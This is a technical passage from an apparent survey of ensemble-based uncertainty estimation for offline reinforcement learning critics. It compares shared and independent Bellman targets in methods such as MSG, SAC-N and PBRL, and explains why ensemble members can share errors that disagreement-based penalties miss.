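The shape of the set mattered most when data were scarce, particularly on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. With plenty of data, the critics' estimates agreed and the sets shrank, so their shape made little difference. Another version replaces the ensemble with a single network that produces different estimates from different random inputs. This version scored about as well as the ellipsoid with less computation, and it includes a fixed random network that plays the same role as a prior function.

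ERSAC makes better use of the critics' disagreement, but none of its sets can reveal an error that all the critics share. Chenreddy and Delage also note that all the critics train towards the same target, so without early stopping, a prior or some other regularizer, they would all give the same estimate at the lowest possible loss.

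## Shared or separate training targets

SAC-N, EDAC and ERSAC train all their critics towards one shared Bellman target, whereas bootstrapped DQN gives each head its own target. The two designs can differ by only two lines of code, but the choice determines whether disagreement about a state spreads to the states that lead to it. Ghasemipour and colleagues argued that sharing a pessimistic target is a mistake, because a penalty for disagreement can turn into a bonus. Their mathematics is correct, but it is less certain that such bonuses caused the failures they found in practice.

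### How uncertainty should travel backwards

On the ledge, five critics valued the jump at −2, 1, 4, 7 and 10. If the policy jumps there, walking in the corridor is worth 0.9 times as much as jumping, so the critics should be almost as uncertain about walking as about jumping. The table shows their targets for walking.

| Target for walking | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 | Critic 4 | Critic 5 | Standard deviation |
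|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each critic's own | −1.8 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Shared mean | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Shared minimum | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 | 0 |

Critics that fit a shared target exactly assign the same value to walking, even though walking leads straight to an action whose value is uncertain. The shared minimum still lowers the value of walking, so a policy trained on it would avoid the corridor. But an alarm based on disagreement would not go off until the robot reached the ledge.

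Osband and colleagues proved a simple version of this in their work on prior functions. Suppose a later state's value is uncertain, with mean μ_Y and variance σ_Y². A learner describes the value of the state before it by a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and minimizes the expected squared difference between independent draws from the two distributions:

(μ − μ_Y)² + σ² + σ_Y²

This is smallest when σ is zero, so the earlier state has no uncertainty. If each network trains only on its own target, the draws are no longer independent, because each network passes its own estimate back along the whole path.

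The right amount of uncertainty to pass back follows from a formula much like the Bellman target. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, derived it for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting:

u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + average of u(s′, a′)

Here ν is the local uncertainty from having seen too few rewards and transitions at that step. If the agent cannot visit a state twice in one episode and average rewards are bounded, u is at least the true variance of the value given the data. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) later found a version that gives this variance exactly, by removing the average effect of random outcomes from the local term.

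The formula adds variances, because adding standard deviations would overestimate the uncertainty. O'Donoghue and colleagues compared an action that leads to one reward of variance σ² with an action that leads through H states, each with a reward of variance σ²/H. After n tries of either action, the uncertainty about its value is σ²/n as a variance, or σ/√n as a standard deviation. Adding the standard deviations along the chain gives σ√(H/n), which is too large by a factor of √H. In a test with H = 10, an agent that explored using this sum took significantly longer to find the better action.

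Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, call an uncertainty estimate "myopic" if it ignores later steps. They tested whether this matters in a grid world where an agent has to open a door of a given colour. The agents learned from recordings of a policy that was expert at most tasks but always failed at some, such as opening doors on the north wall. Before starting, an agent could reject the door colours it was least certain about.

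On the largest grids, agents that rejected colours at random averaged a return of 3.39. An ensemble of 35 critics with prior functions and separate targets averaged 6.53. Random network distillation, which checks only whether the current input is unfamiliar, averaged 2.25. Most starting situations were in the data, so the uncertainty lay in what would happen later.

### How a penalty can become a bonus

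Ghasemipour and colleagues compared two ways of computing the targets. With independent targets, critic i trains towards

y_i = r + γ Q_i(s′, π(s′))

With shared pessimistic targets, every critic trains towards

y = r + γ [mean of Q_j(s′, π(s′)) − standard deviation of Q_j(s′, π(s′))]

In both cases, the agent's last step is to compute a lower confidence bound, the mean minus one standard deviation. The shared version has already subtracted a penalty at every earlier step.

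They analysed infinitely wide networks, which behave like linear models during training. If the target for one recorded pair of state and action rises by 1, the estimate at any other pair changes by a fixed amount. A matrix C collects these amounts. Its entry in row p and column q is the change in the estimate at the next pair (s′, π(s′)) of transition p when the target of transition q rises by 1. In symbols,

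C = Θ(X′, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹

where X lists the recorded pairs and X′ the next pairs. Θ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step at one input changes the output at another.

Critics with different random starting weights still differ at the next pairs after training. Let z be the part of a critic's estimates there that comes from its own starting weights, and let A be the standard deviation of z across critics, called the local spread here. With independent targets, one round of training gives

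new Q(X′) = z + C (R + γ × old Q(X′))

where R lists the rewards. Repeating this many times leads to their Theorem 3.1. Compared with the values that training would give without any pessimism, the lower bound is reduced by

- independent targets: the standard deviation of (1 + γC + γ²C² + …) z
- shared targets: (1 + γC + γ²C² + …) A

Neither penalty depends on the recorded rewards. The theorem assumes that γ‖C‖, the discount times the norm of the matrix C, is below 1, because otherwise training may diverge.

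With independent targets, each critic's deviation propagates back through the data, and the agent then measures the spread among critics. This spread is a standard deviation, so the penalty cannot be negative. With shared targets, the spread among critics stays at A in every round, and the penalty propagates back instead. If C has negative entries, the propagated penalty can become negative.

For example, take two transitions with γ = 0.9, local spreads of 0.5 and 2, and

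C = [[0, −1], [0, 0]]

The −1 means that lowering the second transition's target by 1 raises the estimate at the first transition's next pair by 1. Opposite changes like this are common when a model extrapolates. For example, if a straight line passes through points at x = 0 and x = 1, lowering the point at x = 1 raises the line at x = −1.

With shared targets, the penalty at the second point is 2. This lowers the second transition's target by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which raises the estimate at the first point by 1.8. Subtracting the local spread of 0.5 at the first point still leaves the lower bound 1.3 too high, so the penalty there is 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3, which is a bonus.

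With independent targets, a critic's deviation at the first point is z₁ − 0.9 z₂. If z₁ and z₂ vary independently, the penalty is √(0.5² + 1.8²), or about 1.87. If they always move together, the penalty is still 1.3.

Independent targets can still be unsafe. The lower bound is always at or below the critics' mean, but that mean can be far above the true value. The theorem covers only the mean minus the standard deviation, whereas SAC-N shares the minimum. But the minimum behaves much like a lower confidence bound, so a similar argument should apply.

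### How often the bonus appears

Ghasemipour and colleagues looked for bonuses in 1,000 simulated datasets, using linear critics and a γ of 0.5. Each dataset had 25 transitions with random rewards, and each state and action consisted of 30 random numbers. After discarding runs in which γ‖C‖ was 1 or more, they found 221 with a bonus for at least one next state-action pair. The flaw is easy to produce, but random data are little guide to how often it occurs in a real task or how large it is.

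They also tested neural networks on a task where an agent moves along a line from −1 to 1 and earns a reward near the right end. They removed all data from the middle third and evaluated a policy that always moves right by 0.1. The values should be fairly certain to the right of the gap, because the policy never enters it from there, and uncertain to the left, because the policy has to cross it. An ensemble of 64 critics with independent targets showed this pattern. Critics with shared pessimistic targets gave estimates close to the lower bound of the independent critics, so sharing targets did no obvious harm here.

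Infinitely wide networks did worse than ordinary ones on this task. When Ghasemipour and colleagues widened the networks from 32 to 32,768 units, using the scaling that the theorem assumes, the standard deviations became very small and the pattern disappeared. They suspect that such networks cannot learn features from the data. With a different scaling that allows feature learning, the pattern remained even in the widest networks. The theorem identifies a real flaw in shared targets but doesn't explain why ordinary networks with independent targets produce useful disagreement.

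### MSG

The algorithm that Ghasemipour and colleagues built on independent targets is called MSG, short for Model Standard-deviation Gradients. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of recorded transitions and, for each, a next action from the policy.
2. Compute each critic's target from a slowly updated copy of that critic alone.
3. Update each critic to reduce its squared error plus α times a regularizer.
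4. Update the policy to raise the critics' mean estimate minus 4 or 8 times their standard deviation.

SAC-N would need about 19,000 critics to subtract four standard deviations. If the critics' disagreement were as large as their error, subtracting two standard deviations would normally be plenty. The D4RL tests included no penalty smaller than four standard deviations, so they don't show whether one that large was necessary.

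The regularizer, which resembles the one in CQL, is the average value estimate for the policy's actions minus the average for the recorded actions. It therefore lowers the values of actions the policy prefers and raises those of actions in the data. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that it can be necessary when the data are narrow, such as recordings of only an expert. They believe that critics cannot predict the values of bad actions if the data contain none. They found that it can also be necessary in tasks like Hopper or Walker2d, where small deviations can have large consequences.

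MSG did best on the AntMaze tasks. "Medium" and "large" refer here to the size of the maze.

| AntMaze task | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics | α with 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 74.0 | 87.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 | 0.5 |
| Small, diverse | 84.0 | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 | 1.0 |
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 | 0.5 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 | 0.5 |
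| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 | 0 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 | 0.1 |

The "large, play" result is the most informative, because the regularizer was off and disagreement was the only penalty. Larger ensembles clearly helped on the large mazes. On the walking and running robots, increasing the ensemble from 4 to 64 critics made no noticeable difference, and MSG was roughly level with the best existing methods. Ghasemipour and colleagues chose the multiple and α separately for each task by running the policies in the simulator, and they took the CQL and IQL scores from earlier papers.

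They then replaced the independent targets with shared ones. On the medium and large mazes, both the shared lower bound and the shared minimum failed completely, with 4 critics and with 64. On the robot tasks, they used 12 datasets and found a less uniform result:

- With 4 critics, the shared lower bound did worse than a single critic, while the shared minimum matched MSG.
- With 64 critics, the shared minimum's performance dropped significantly on 7 of the 12 datasets, while MSG's stayed the same.

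### Bonus or too much pessimism?

Ghasemipour and colleagues see these failures as support for their theorem, but they did not check whether the failed runs contained bonuses. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness*, give almost the opposite explanation. They think shared targets fail on AntMaze because the targets are too pessimistic, which makes it hard to learn better behaviour from unfamiliar actions. Their algorithm uses a shared minimum for the walking and running robots and independent targets for AntMaze.

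Theorem 3.1 allows for both kinds of failure. If all the entries of C are positive or zero, the shared penalty is at least as large as the independent one, because it adds standard deviations where independent targets can add variances. This is the mistake that O'Donoghue and colleagues described, and it grows with the length of the path. Suppose a policy passes through 100 states, each with a local spread of 1 that is independent of the others, and each estimate passes unchanged to the state before it except for a discount of 0.99. The penalty at the start is

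- shared targets: 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … ≈ 63.4
- independent targets: √(1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) ≈ 6.6

AntMaze has long paths and a reward only at the end, so a penalty that is nearly ten times too large could easily prevent the agent from learning the route to the goal.

Too much pessimism could also explain some of the drops on the robot tasks. Going from 4 critics to 64 raises the minimum's penalty from about 1.0 to 2.3 standard deviations at every step, whereas MSG's penalty in standard deviations does not depend on the number of critics. An and colleagues used only 10 critics for SAC-N on HalfCheetah, so 64 may be too many there. But they used 200 to 500 on Hopper, so too much pessimism is less likely to explain any drop on that robot.

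A test with simulated buses shows how far a shared minimum can lower value estimates. *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) trained agents to decide how long buses should wait at stops, with random traffic and passenger arrivals. The agents had 10 critics and gathered their own data. Their value estimates were on average 673 too low when the target was the shared minimum, and 16 too high when it was the shared mean. The policies trained with the shared mean also earned more reward with all three random seeds.

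The critics in that test shared a target with or without the pessimism, so removing it was enough to improve the result. The AntMaze comparison changed two things at once, since MSG's targets are independent and have no penalty. Testing a shared mean target with MSG's penalty on the policy would separate the two effects. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried a shared mean on the line task but not in their benchmark comparisons. The door task suggests that independent targets would still have an advantage, because disagreement under a shared mean includes only the local spread.

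### Cheaper ensembles

MSG with 64 separate networks trains at about a ninth of the speed of a single network. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore tested three kinds of ensemble whose members share parameters:

- **Multi-head** ensembles share all layers except the last, as in bootstrapped DQN.
- **MIMO** (multi-input, multi-output) ensembles pass several copies of the input through one network, which outputs a separate prediction for each copy.
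- **Batch ensembles** share each layer's weights but multiply the layer's inputs and outputs by numbers specific to each member.

| Ensemble | Speed, 4 members | Speed, 64 members |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Multi-head | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| MIMO | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Batch ensemble | 0.72 | 0.29 |

Speeds are relative to a single network with the regularizer. Batch ensembles did best of the three methods on the walking and running robots. On AntMaze, all three were very unreliable and failed with most settings, with either 4 or 64 members. All three used independent targets, so independent targets alone were not enough. One likely reason is that training one member also changes the shared weights, which changes the other members' estimates. The tests did not isolate this effect.

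*Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* revives the batch-ensemble idea with a shared target. Member k's weights in a layer are

W_k = W ∘ (v_k s_kᵀ)

where W is common to all members, v_k and s_k are two short lists of numbers specific to member k, and ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. In a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, each extra member adds 512 numbers instead of 65,536. All members train towards the minimum of their estimates plus SAC's bonus for randomness, and another term rewards the policy for giving recorded actions a high probability.

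The rank-one network averaged 83.6 on 15 D4RL robot datasets, compared with 71.2 for EDAC with 10 critics and 74.4 for PBRL, an ensemble method that also penalizes sampled actions outside the data. It took 17.8 seconds per 1,000 training steps on Hopper's medium dataset, against 103 for PBRL. But the tests did not include AntMaze, where both shared targets and shared parameters had failed. The method was also very sensitive to the number of members, as results on Walker2d's medium-expert dataset show:

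| Members | Average return | Average value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 300 billion |
| 5 | 92.9 | 410 |
| 10 | 112.8 | 373 |
| 15 | 23 | −5 million |
| 20 | 0.4 | −2 trillion |

Only a narrow range of ensemble sizes worked. With two members, the estimates exploded, and with 15 or more they collapsed. The collapse fits the idea that a shared minimum can add too much pessimism at every step.

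Zanger and colleagues had more success with shared layers. They generated rewards with a fixed random function, as Wahab and colleagues did for exploration, and trained a network to predict the resulting values, using its own estimates in the targets. They used the network's squared error to measure uncertainty and proved that, for infinitely wide networks, half of this error equals, on average, the variance of an ensemble with independent targets. A version with several heads on shared layers scored 6.72 on the largest door grids, slightly above the 35-critic ensemble's 6.53.

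Each head in this method learns the values of a different random function. This gives the heads a lasting source of difference that is absent when they all predict the same real reward.

### When independent targets fail

The clearest evidence against independent targets comes from agents that gather their own data. Zhang and colleagues mixed the two kinds of target in RE-SAC, an algorithm with an ensemble of critics:

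target estimate = w × (critic's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (smallest estimate)

At w = 0 the critics share the minimum as their target, and at w = 1 their targets are fully independent. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final raw return (not the D4RL score) over five random seeds on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant.

| Weight on own estimate (w) | Ant | HalfCheetah |
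|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14,045 ± 3,087 | 4,199 ± 4,128 |
| 0.25 | 8,929 ± 6,971 | 8,170 ± 1,977 |
| 0.5 | 5,375 ± 6,876 | 12,311 ± 3,250 |
| 0.75 | 4,564 ± 9,154 | 13,157 ± 2,978 |
| 1 | −11 ± 8 | 16,609 ± 5,711 |

The best choice of targets for one robot was the worst for the other. With fully independent targets, training on Ant collapsed with every seed. Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off between stability and diversity that depends on the task and settings, but they do not identify the cause of the collapse. It may be that an independent target does nothing to correct a critic's overestimates, so the only safeguard is the policy's penalty, which MSG makes very large.

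The HalfCheetah column also makes sharing look more harmful than it is. In the same paper, SAC-N also trains all its critics on a shared minimum, and it averaged 19,133 on HalfCheetah, more than any setting in the table. The low score at w = 0 must therefore depend partly on other features of RE-SAC, such as a term that keeps the critics' weights near fixed values.

These agents could act and correct some of their errors, so the results do not directly contradict MSG's success with fixed datasets. But the results show that independent targets are not a safe default. Disagreement that travels back from later states is more informative, but an agent can use it only if the critics' estimates remain stable.

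## Why ensemble members can make the same mistake

When critics are trained on independent targets, their disagreement about later states spreads to earlier ones, but if they agree on a wrong value, there is no disagreement to spread. In one setting, disagreement multiplied by a large enough number is provably at least as large as the error. The proof assumes that the critics can represent the true values, which isn't guaranteed for neural networks on a real task.

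### What a valid bound must satisfy

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, defined the condition that a penalty has to meet in offline learning. Suppose the agent already has value estimates for the next step. The true update for a state and action is the expected reward plus the expected estimate at the next state. The agent can only approximate this update from its data. A penalty Γ is valid at level ξ if, with probability at least 1 − ξ,

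|estimated update(s, a) − true update(s, a)| ≤ Γ(s, a) for every state, action and step

All of these inequalities must hold at once, because the policy might choose one of the few actions whose penalty is too small. The probability is over possible datasets, so if researchers collected many in the same way, Γ would be large enough everywhere in a fraction 1 − ξ of them.

Jin and colleagues consider tasks with H steps, no discounting, and rewards between 0 and 1. Their agent works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the updates, subtracts Γ, keeps the results within the range of possible values, and takes the action with the highest result. If Γ is valid, the agent's total reward falls short of the best policy's by at most

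2 × sum over steps of the average Γ along the best policy's path

The guarantee depends only on the path the best policy takes, so missing records of bad actions don't weaken it. The goal is a penalty Γ that is both valid and small, because a penalty of a million for every action would be valid but would make the guarantee useless.

Jin and colleagues found one for linear problems. Each pair of state and action has a known list of d features, φ, and both the expected rewards and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of those features. The penalty is

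Γ = β × √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

where Λ adds up φφᵀ over the recorded pairs, plus λ times the identity matrix. The square root is large for pairs whose features differ from those in the data. With λ = 1, the penalty is valid if

β = c × d × H × √log(2dHK/ξ)

where K is the number of recorded episodes and c is a constant that the proof leaves unspecified. The factor H allows for values as large as H. For 10 features, 100 steps, 10,000 episodes and ξ = 0.05, the remaining factor is about 45c. Even in this favourable case, a designer cannot read off how many standard deviations to subtract.

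### When disagreement supplies the bound

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, connected this penalty to ensembles. They assume that each target is a weighted sum of the features plus normal noise of variance 1, and that each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. The posterior variance of the value estimate is then φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ, which is the square of Jin and colleagues' penalty without β. If the critics are random draws from this posterior, as in Osband and colleagues' linear procedure with prior functions, their standard deviation estimates the penalty without β.

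If each state-action pair has its own entry in a table, the formula simplifies to 1/√(n + λ), where n is the number of records of that pair. With λ = 1, the standard deviation is 1 for a pair with no records, 0.30 for one with 10 records and 0.10 for one with 100.

The step to neural networks is harder. In the linear case, the λ term keeps estimates reasonable where data are missing. Bai and colleagues found that the equivalent for networks, a penalty on large weights, was not enough. Their algorithm, PBRL, therefore adds invented training pairs that combine recorded states with actions from the current policy. They proved that such pairs give a valid penalty in the linear setting if each comes with its true Bellman target, but nobody can compute this target without seeing what the action does. PBRL instead uses

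target for critic k = Q_k(s, a) − β_ood × standard deviation of the critics

Suppose three critics value an untried action at 19, 20 and 21, a standard deviation of 0.8. With β_ood = 1, their targets are 18.2, 19.2 and 20.2. If the critics reach these targets and the policy still prefers the action, the next targets are another 0.8 lower. Enough repetitions can reduce even an overestimate that the critics share, unless they agree exactly, in which case the penalty is zero and the target never falls. But the total reduction depends on the length of training and on β_ood, which Bai and colleagues gradually lower, so it no longer measures uncertainty.

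They compared several ways to control estimates outside the data, including penalizing large weights and starting from pessimistic values. Only training on the invented pairs worked reasonably well, and giving those pairs a target of zero made the critics' estimates far too low.

Bai and colleagues also trained 10 networks on 60 points in a plane, and the networks' disagreement rose smoothly with distance from the data. However, the true function was itself a randomly generated neural network, a kind of function the ensemble could be expected to learn. On the simulated robot Walker2d, disagreement was lowest for recorded actions, slightly higher after small random changes to them, and high after large changes and for random actions. An and colleagues had found much the same for SAC-N, but neither of these tests on actions compared disagreement with the true error.

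### When the true values have a different form

An invented example shows how much the linear assumption contributes. A motor setting x ranges from 0 to 2. The dataset has 100 records at x = 0, with an average outcome of 0, and 100 at x = 1, with an average outcome of 1. The ensemble consists of straight lines drawn from the posterior, with λ = 1 and noise of variance 1. At x = 2, the formulas above give a mean estimate of 1.97 and a standard deviation of 0.22.

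| What happens beyond x = 1 | True value at x = 2 | Error of the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| The line continues | 2 | 0.1 |
| The value levels off | 1 | 4.4 |
| The robot tips over | −5 | 31 |

The ensemble's estimates are the same in all three cases because the data are the same. Its small standard deviation is justified only if the true function is a straight line. More data at the same two settings would make the error harder to detect. With a million records at each setting, the lines would agree almost perfectly at x = 2, even though the robot would still tip over.

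Neural networks are flexible enough to avoid this error, but networks in an ensemble can still share other errors. Jiménez and colleagues distinguish approximation error, which arises when no member of a model family can match the true function, from estimation bias, which arises when training does not find the member that does. Large networks have practically no approximation error, but they still have estimation bias, because it comes from limited data and from the regularization that makes learning from limited data possible. Networks trained with the same data and regularization are likely to share this bias.

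*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is more favourable to ensembles. Its experiments suggest that most of the epistemic uncertainty in a network's predictions comes from the randomness of training, which ensembles do capture. But a mistake that every training run makes does not cause variation between runs, so this finding does not rule out a large bias.

### Rewards cancel out of the disagreement

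In very wide networks, the critics' disagreement does not depend on the recorded rewards at all. Zanger and colleagues derived what an infinitely wide critic learns when it evaluates a fixed policy with its own Bellman targets. For any state-action pair x, critic i ends up with

Q_i(x) = M(x) r + [Q_i⁰(x) − M(x) (Q_i⁰(X) − γ Q_i⁰(X′))]

Here r lists the recorded rewards, X lists the recorded pairs, and X′ lists the next pairs. Q_i⁰ is the critic's function before training. M(x) is a row of numbers that depends on the discount, the network's architecture and the recorded inputs, but not on the starting weights.

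The bracket differs between critics, but the rewards appear only in the first term, which is the same for every critic. The rewards therefore cancel when one critic's estimate is subtracted from another's. They also cancel in the penalty in MSG's Theorem 3.1.

Multiplying every reward in a task by 100 would therefore multiply the true values, the mean estimates and the error of the mean by 100, but leave the disagreement unchanged. An agent that had subtracted two standard deviations would then have to subtract 200 to get the same protection. This may be one reason Upadhyay found that no single multiple suits every task, although those experiments used ordinary networks.

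Some of these failures are unavoidable, because no calculation from the data can distinguish two tasks that differ only in what happens outside it. But the wide-network result implies that disagreement also fails to reflect some evidence in the data. Suppose the rewards for neighbouring motor settings alternate between −10 and 10 in one dataset and are always 1 in another. Extrapolating from the first dataset is clearly riskier, yet ensemble disagreement would be the same for both.

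The result applies to a fixed policy. When the agent also learns its policy, the rewards influence which actions the policy takes in the next states, and those actions are part of X′. Rewards can then change the disagreement indirectly, by leading the policy to more or less familiar actions, but the disagreement still does not reflect how erratic the recorded values are.

### How feature learning may change this

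The rewards cancel because M(x) is the same for every critic and never changes during training. Ordinary networks instead learn features from their data, and these features depend on both the targets and the starting weights. Each critic therefore extends the recorded rewards to new inputs differently, so the rewards no longer cancel exactly. For example, critics might learn different features from erratic values and disagree more about those values.

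The line task that Ghasemipour and colleagues used suggests that very wide networks need feature learning to disagree in the right places. But feature learning does not necessarily make disagreement match the error, and it can also make networks more alike. According to *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations in Mean Field* (2023), it can reduce the variation in predictions that comes from a network's limited width.

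*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) found that sufficiently wide feature-learning networks behave almost identically whatever their width. Their loss curves nearly coincided throughout training on a simple image task, and early in training on harder tasks such as language modelling. Narrower networks vary more with their starting weights, but averaging many of them does not reproduce a wide network. They therefore share a deviation from the wide network that a larger ensemble would not remove.

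If critics followed the same pattern, wider critics would disagree less but still share any error in the function they all approach. But the widest networks on the line task did not fit this pattern, and the evidence for consistency across widths comes from supervised learning, where the targets stay fixed during training.

### A detector that never receives the rewards

The blind spot also matters for Zanger and colleagues' cheaper substitute for an ensemble, universal value-function uncertainties (UVU). Its network never trains on the task's rewards, only on rewards invented from a fixed random function g:

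g(s, a) − γ g(s′, a′)

Its error in predicting g measures the uncertainty.

In the robot's ledge example, suppose that the policy jumps, g is 3 for the jump, and the network happens to predict −1, an error of −4. No record of the jump exists to correct it. If g is 1 for walking in the corridor, the invented reward for walking is 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.7. The network's target for walking is then −1.7 + 0.9 × (−1) = −2.6, which is 3.6 below g. The error has moved back one step and been discounted once, as uncertainty about the jump should be. But the calculation would be the same if jumping gave a reward of −5 or 100.

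UVU matches the variance of a wide ensemble in the infinite-width limit, so it also misses errors that the ensemble's members share. With M heads, half its average squared error has the same distribution as the variance measured from M + 1 independent critics. At ordinary widths, UVU is arguably worse than an ensemble at detecting shared errors, because the rewards can affect an ensemble's features but can affect UVU only through the policy.

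The blind spot did little harm in the door task. Across six grid sizes, UVU's average return stayed within 0.3 of the 35-critic ensemble's and was higher on the three largest. The task mainly required an agent to recognize that its policy would depart from the recorded behaviour, which requires only states and actions. The test could not show how UVU performs when two equally unfamiliar actions have very different errors.

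### Reverting to a constant

Critics may also agree far from the training data because each gives nearly the same value for any unfamiliar input. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often move towards a constant. This constant is close to the best single prediction the network could make without seeing its input. For a network trained on squared error, as critics usually are, that prediction is the average of the training targets.

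Kang and colleagues trace this behaviour to the network's layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. After training, the weights respond mainly to a few directions in which the features of the training data lie. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so the multiplication shrinks them, and they shrink further with each layer. By the last layer, they are so small that the biases largely determine the output. When the researchers set the features in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant. They also proved that features can shrink in this way in a simplified network.

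They tested the idea on eight datasets:

| Dataset | Training data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Small photographs | Corrupted photographs |
| ImageNet | Photographs | Sketches and other artistic versions |
| OfficeHome | Product pictures of furniture | Photos, clip art and art |
| BREEDS living-17 | Living things | Different subtypes of the same classes |
| BREEDS non-living-26 | Objects | Different subtypes of the same classes |
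| WILDS Amazon | Product reviews | Misclassified reviews by other users |
| SkinLesionPixels | Images of skin | Images of patients from other countries |
| UTKFace | Faces, with ages | Blurred faces |

Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar the test data were by training a simple classifier to distinguish them from the training data. The more easily the classifier could distinguish the two, the closer the main network's predictions generally were to the constant.

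They also found exceptions. When they altered images of handwritten digits to make a network misclassify them, its features grew instead of shrinking, and its predictions moved away from the constant. When they added speckled noise to the faces, the network predicted higher ages, possibly because the rough texture resembles wrinkles. The altered digits are the more worrying exception for reinforcement learning because training also adjusts an actor's output to change another network's prediction, so critics may not revert to the constant for the actions it outputs.

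If critics did revert to a constant, their disagreement could rise just outside the data and then fall farther away. Suppose the training targets average 50. Critics that share their data and targets would all approach 50 for inputs far from the data, whatever the true values were. Independent targets might leave some disagreement, because each critic's targets would have a slightly different average.

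The policy could also come to favor actions whose estimates revert to the constant. If a robot is about to fall and every recorded action in that state is worth about 10, an untried action whose estimate had reverted to 50 would look much better, and the critics would agree on that estimate.

Reversion can be useful if the constant favours a cautious action. In one of Kang and colleagues' tests, a network predicted the reward for naming an image's class or abstaining. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the average reward for naming any given class was −3.5, so the network abstained more often as the images became noisier. An offline dataset provides this safeguard only if its average targets happen to favour a safe action.

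All of this evidence comes from supervised learning on images and text. Kang and colleagues left Q-learning to future work, and they measured how close predictions were to a constant, not how much several networks disagreed. Critics for the simulated robots take far fewer numbers as input, and their targets keep changing. The available evidence on critics suggests the opposite pattern. On the robot tasks, disagreement was higher for random actions, and Nikulin and colleagues found that it kept growing during training. But those tests paired unfamiliar actions with familiar states. A deployed robot whose camera shows something new would be in a situation more like Kang and colleagues' experiments.

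### How the policy selects shared errors

Shared errors do more damage because the policy selects actions with the highest estimates. Jin and colleagues call this link between the data's errors and the policy's choices "spurious correlation". Their example is a one-step task where every action has a true average reward of 0 and each recorded reward contains random noise of variance 1. The average of 100 records is typically off by 0.1, compared with 1 for a single record. The action with the highest recorded average is therefore likely to be one with only a few recorded rewards that happened to be high.

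A penalty that grows as records become scarcer solves this problem, but an ensemble may not supply one if its members all train on the same records without resampling or added noise. If an action's only record shows a lucky reward of 2.5, every critic can learn to predict 2.5, and they all make the same error.

A lower confidence bound filters out actions the critics disagree on, but not actions whose values they all overestimate. In the following example, three critics evaluate one recorded action and three untried ones.

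| Action | True value | Estimates | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 10 | 9, 10, 11 | 10 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| Untried A | 0 | 5, 30, 55 | 30 | 20.4 | −10.8 |
| Untried B | 0 | 19, 20, 21 | 20 | 0.8 | 18.4 |
| Untried C | 20 | −11, −10, −9 | −10 | 0.8 | −11.6 |

A policy that maximized the mean would choose A. Maximizing the lower bound correctly rules out A but selects B, which is worth 10 less than the recorded action. Maximizing the smallest estimate also selects B. The critics' error is even larger for C, but it only makes the agent miss an opportunity.

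The danger grows with the number of actions. Suppose every untried action has a true value of 0, the critics' disagreement is always 10, and their shared error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The agent subtracts two standard deviations, or 20. For an action picked at random, the bound is too high only about 2 percent of the time. But the policy picks the action with the highest bound:

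| Untried actions to choose from | Average shared error of the chosen action | Average bound of the chosen action (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −20 |
| 10 | 15.4 | −4.6 |
| 100 | 25.1 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 32.4 | 12.4 |
| 10,000 | 38.5 | 18.5 |

Adding critics would not change these numbers, because the errors are shared. To keep all 1,000 bounds below the true value with 95 percent probability, the agent would have to subtract about 3.9 standard deviations. For the correlated critics described earlier, whose standard deviation was 10 but whose mean was typically off by 28, it would have to subtract about 11 standard deviations. This is why Jin and colleagues require a penalty to be valid for every state and action at once.

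The table assumes that the actions' errors are independent. Neighbouring motor settings usually have similar errors, so a continuous range of actions does not give the policy unlimited chances to find an overestimate. However, the policy makes a new choice in every state, and each overestimate it selects can enter the Bellman targets for earlier states.

One remedy is to restrict the search while the critics are still unreliable. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an ensemble alone does not estimate uncertainty well enough in practice. Their algorithm, SCORE, penalizes disagreement. Like Zheng's, it also adds a term that pulls the policy towards the recorded actions and fades during training.

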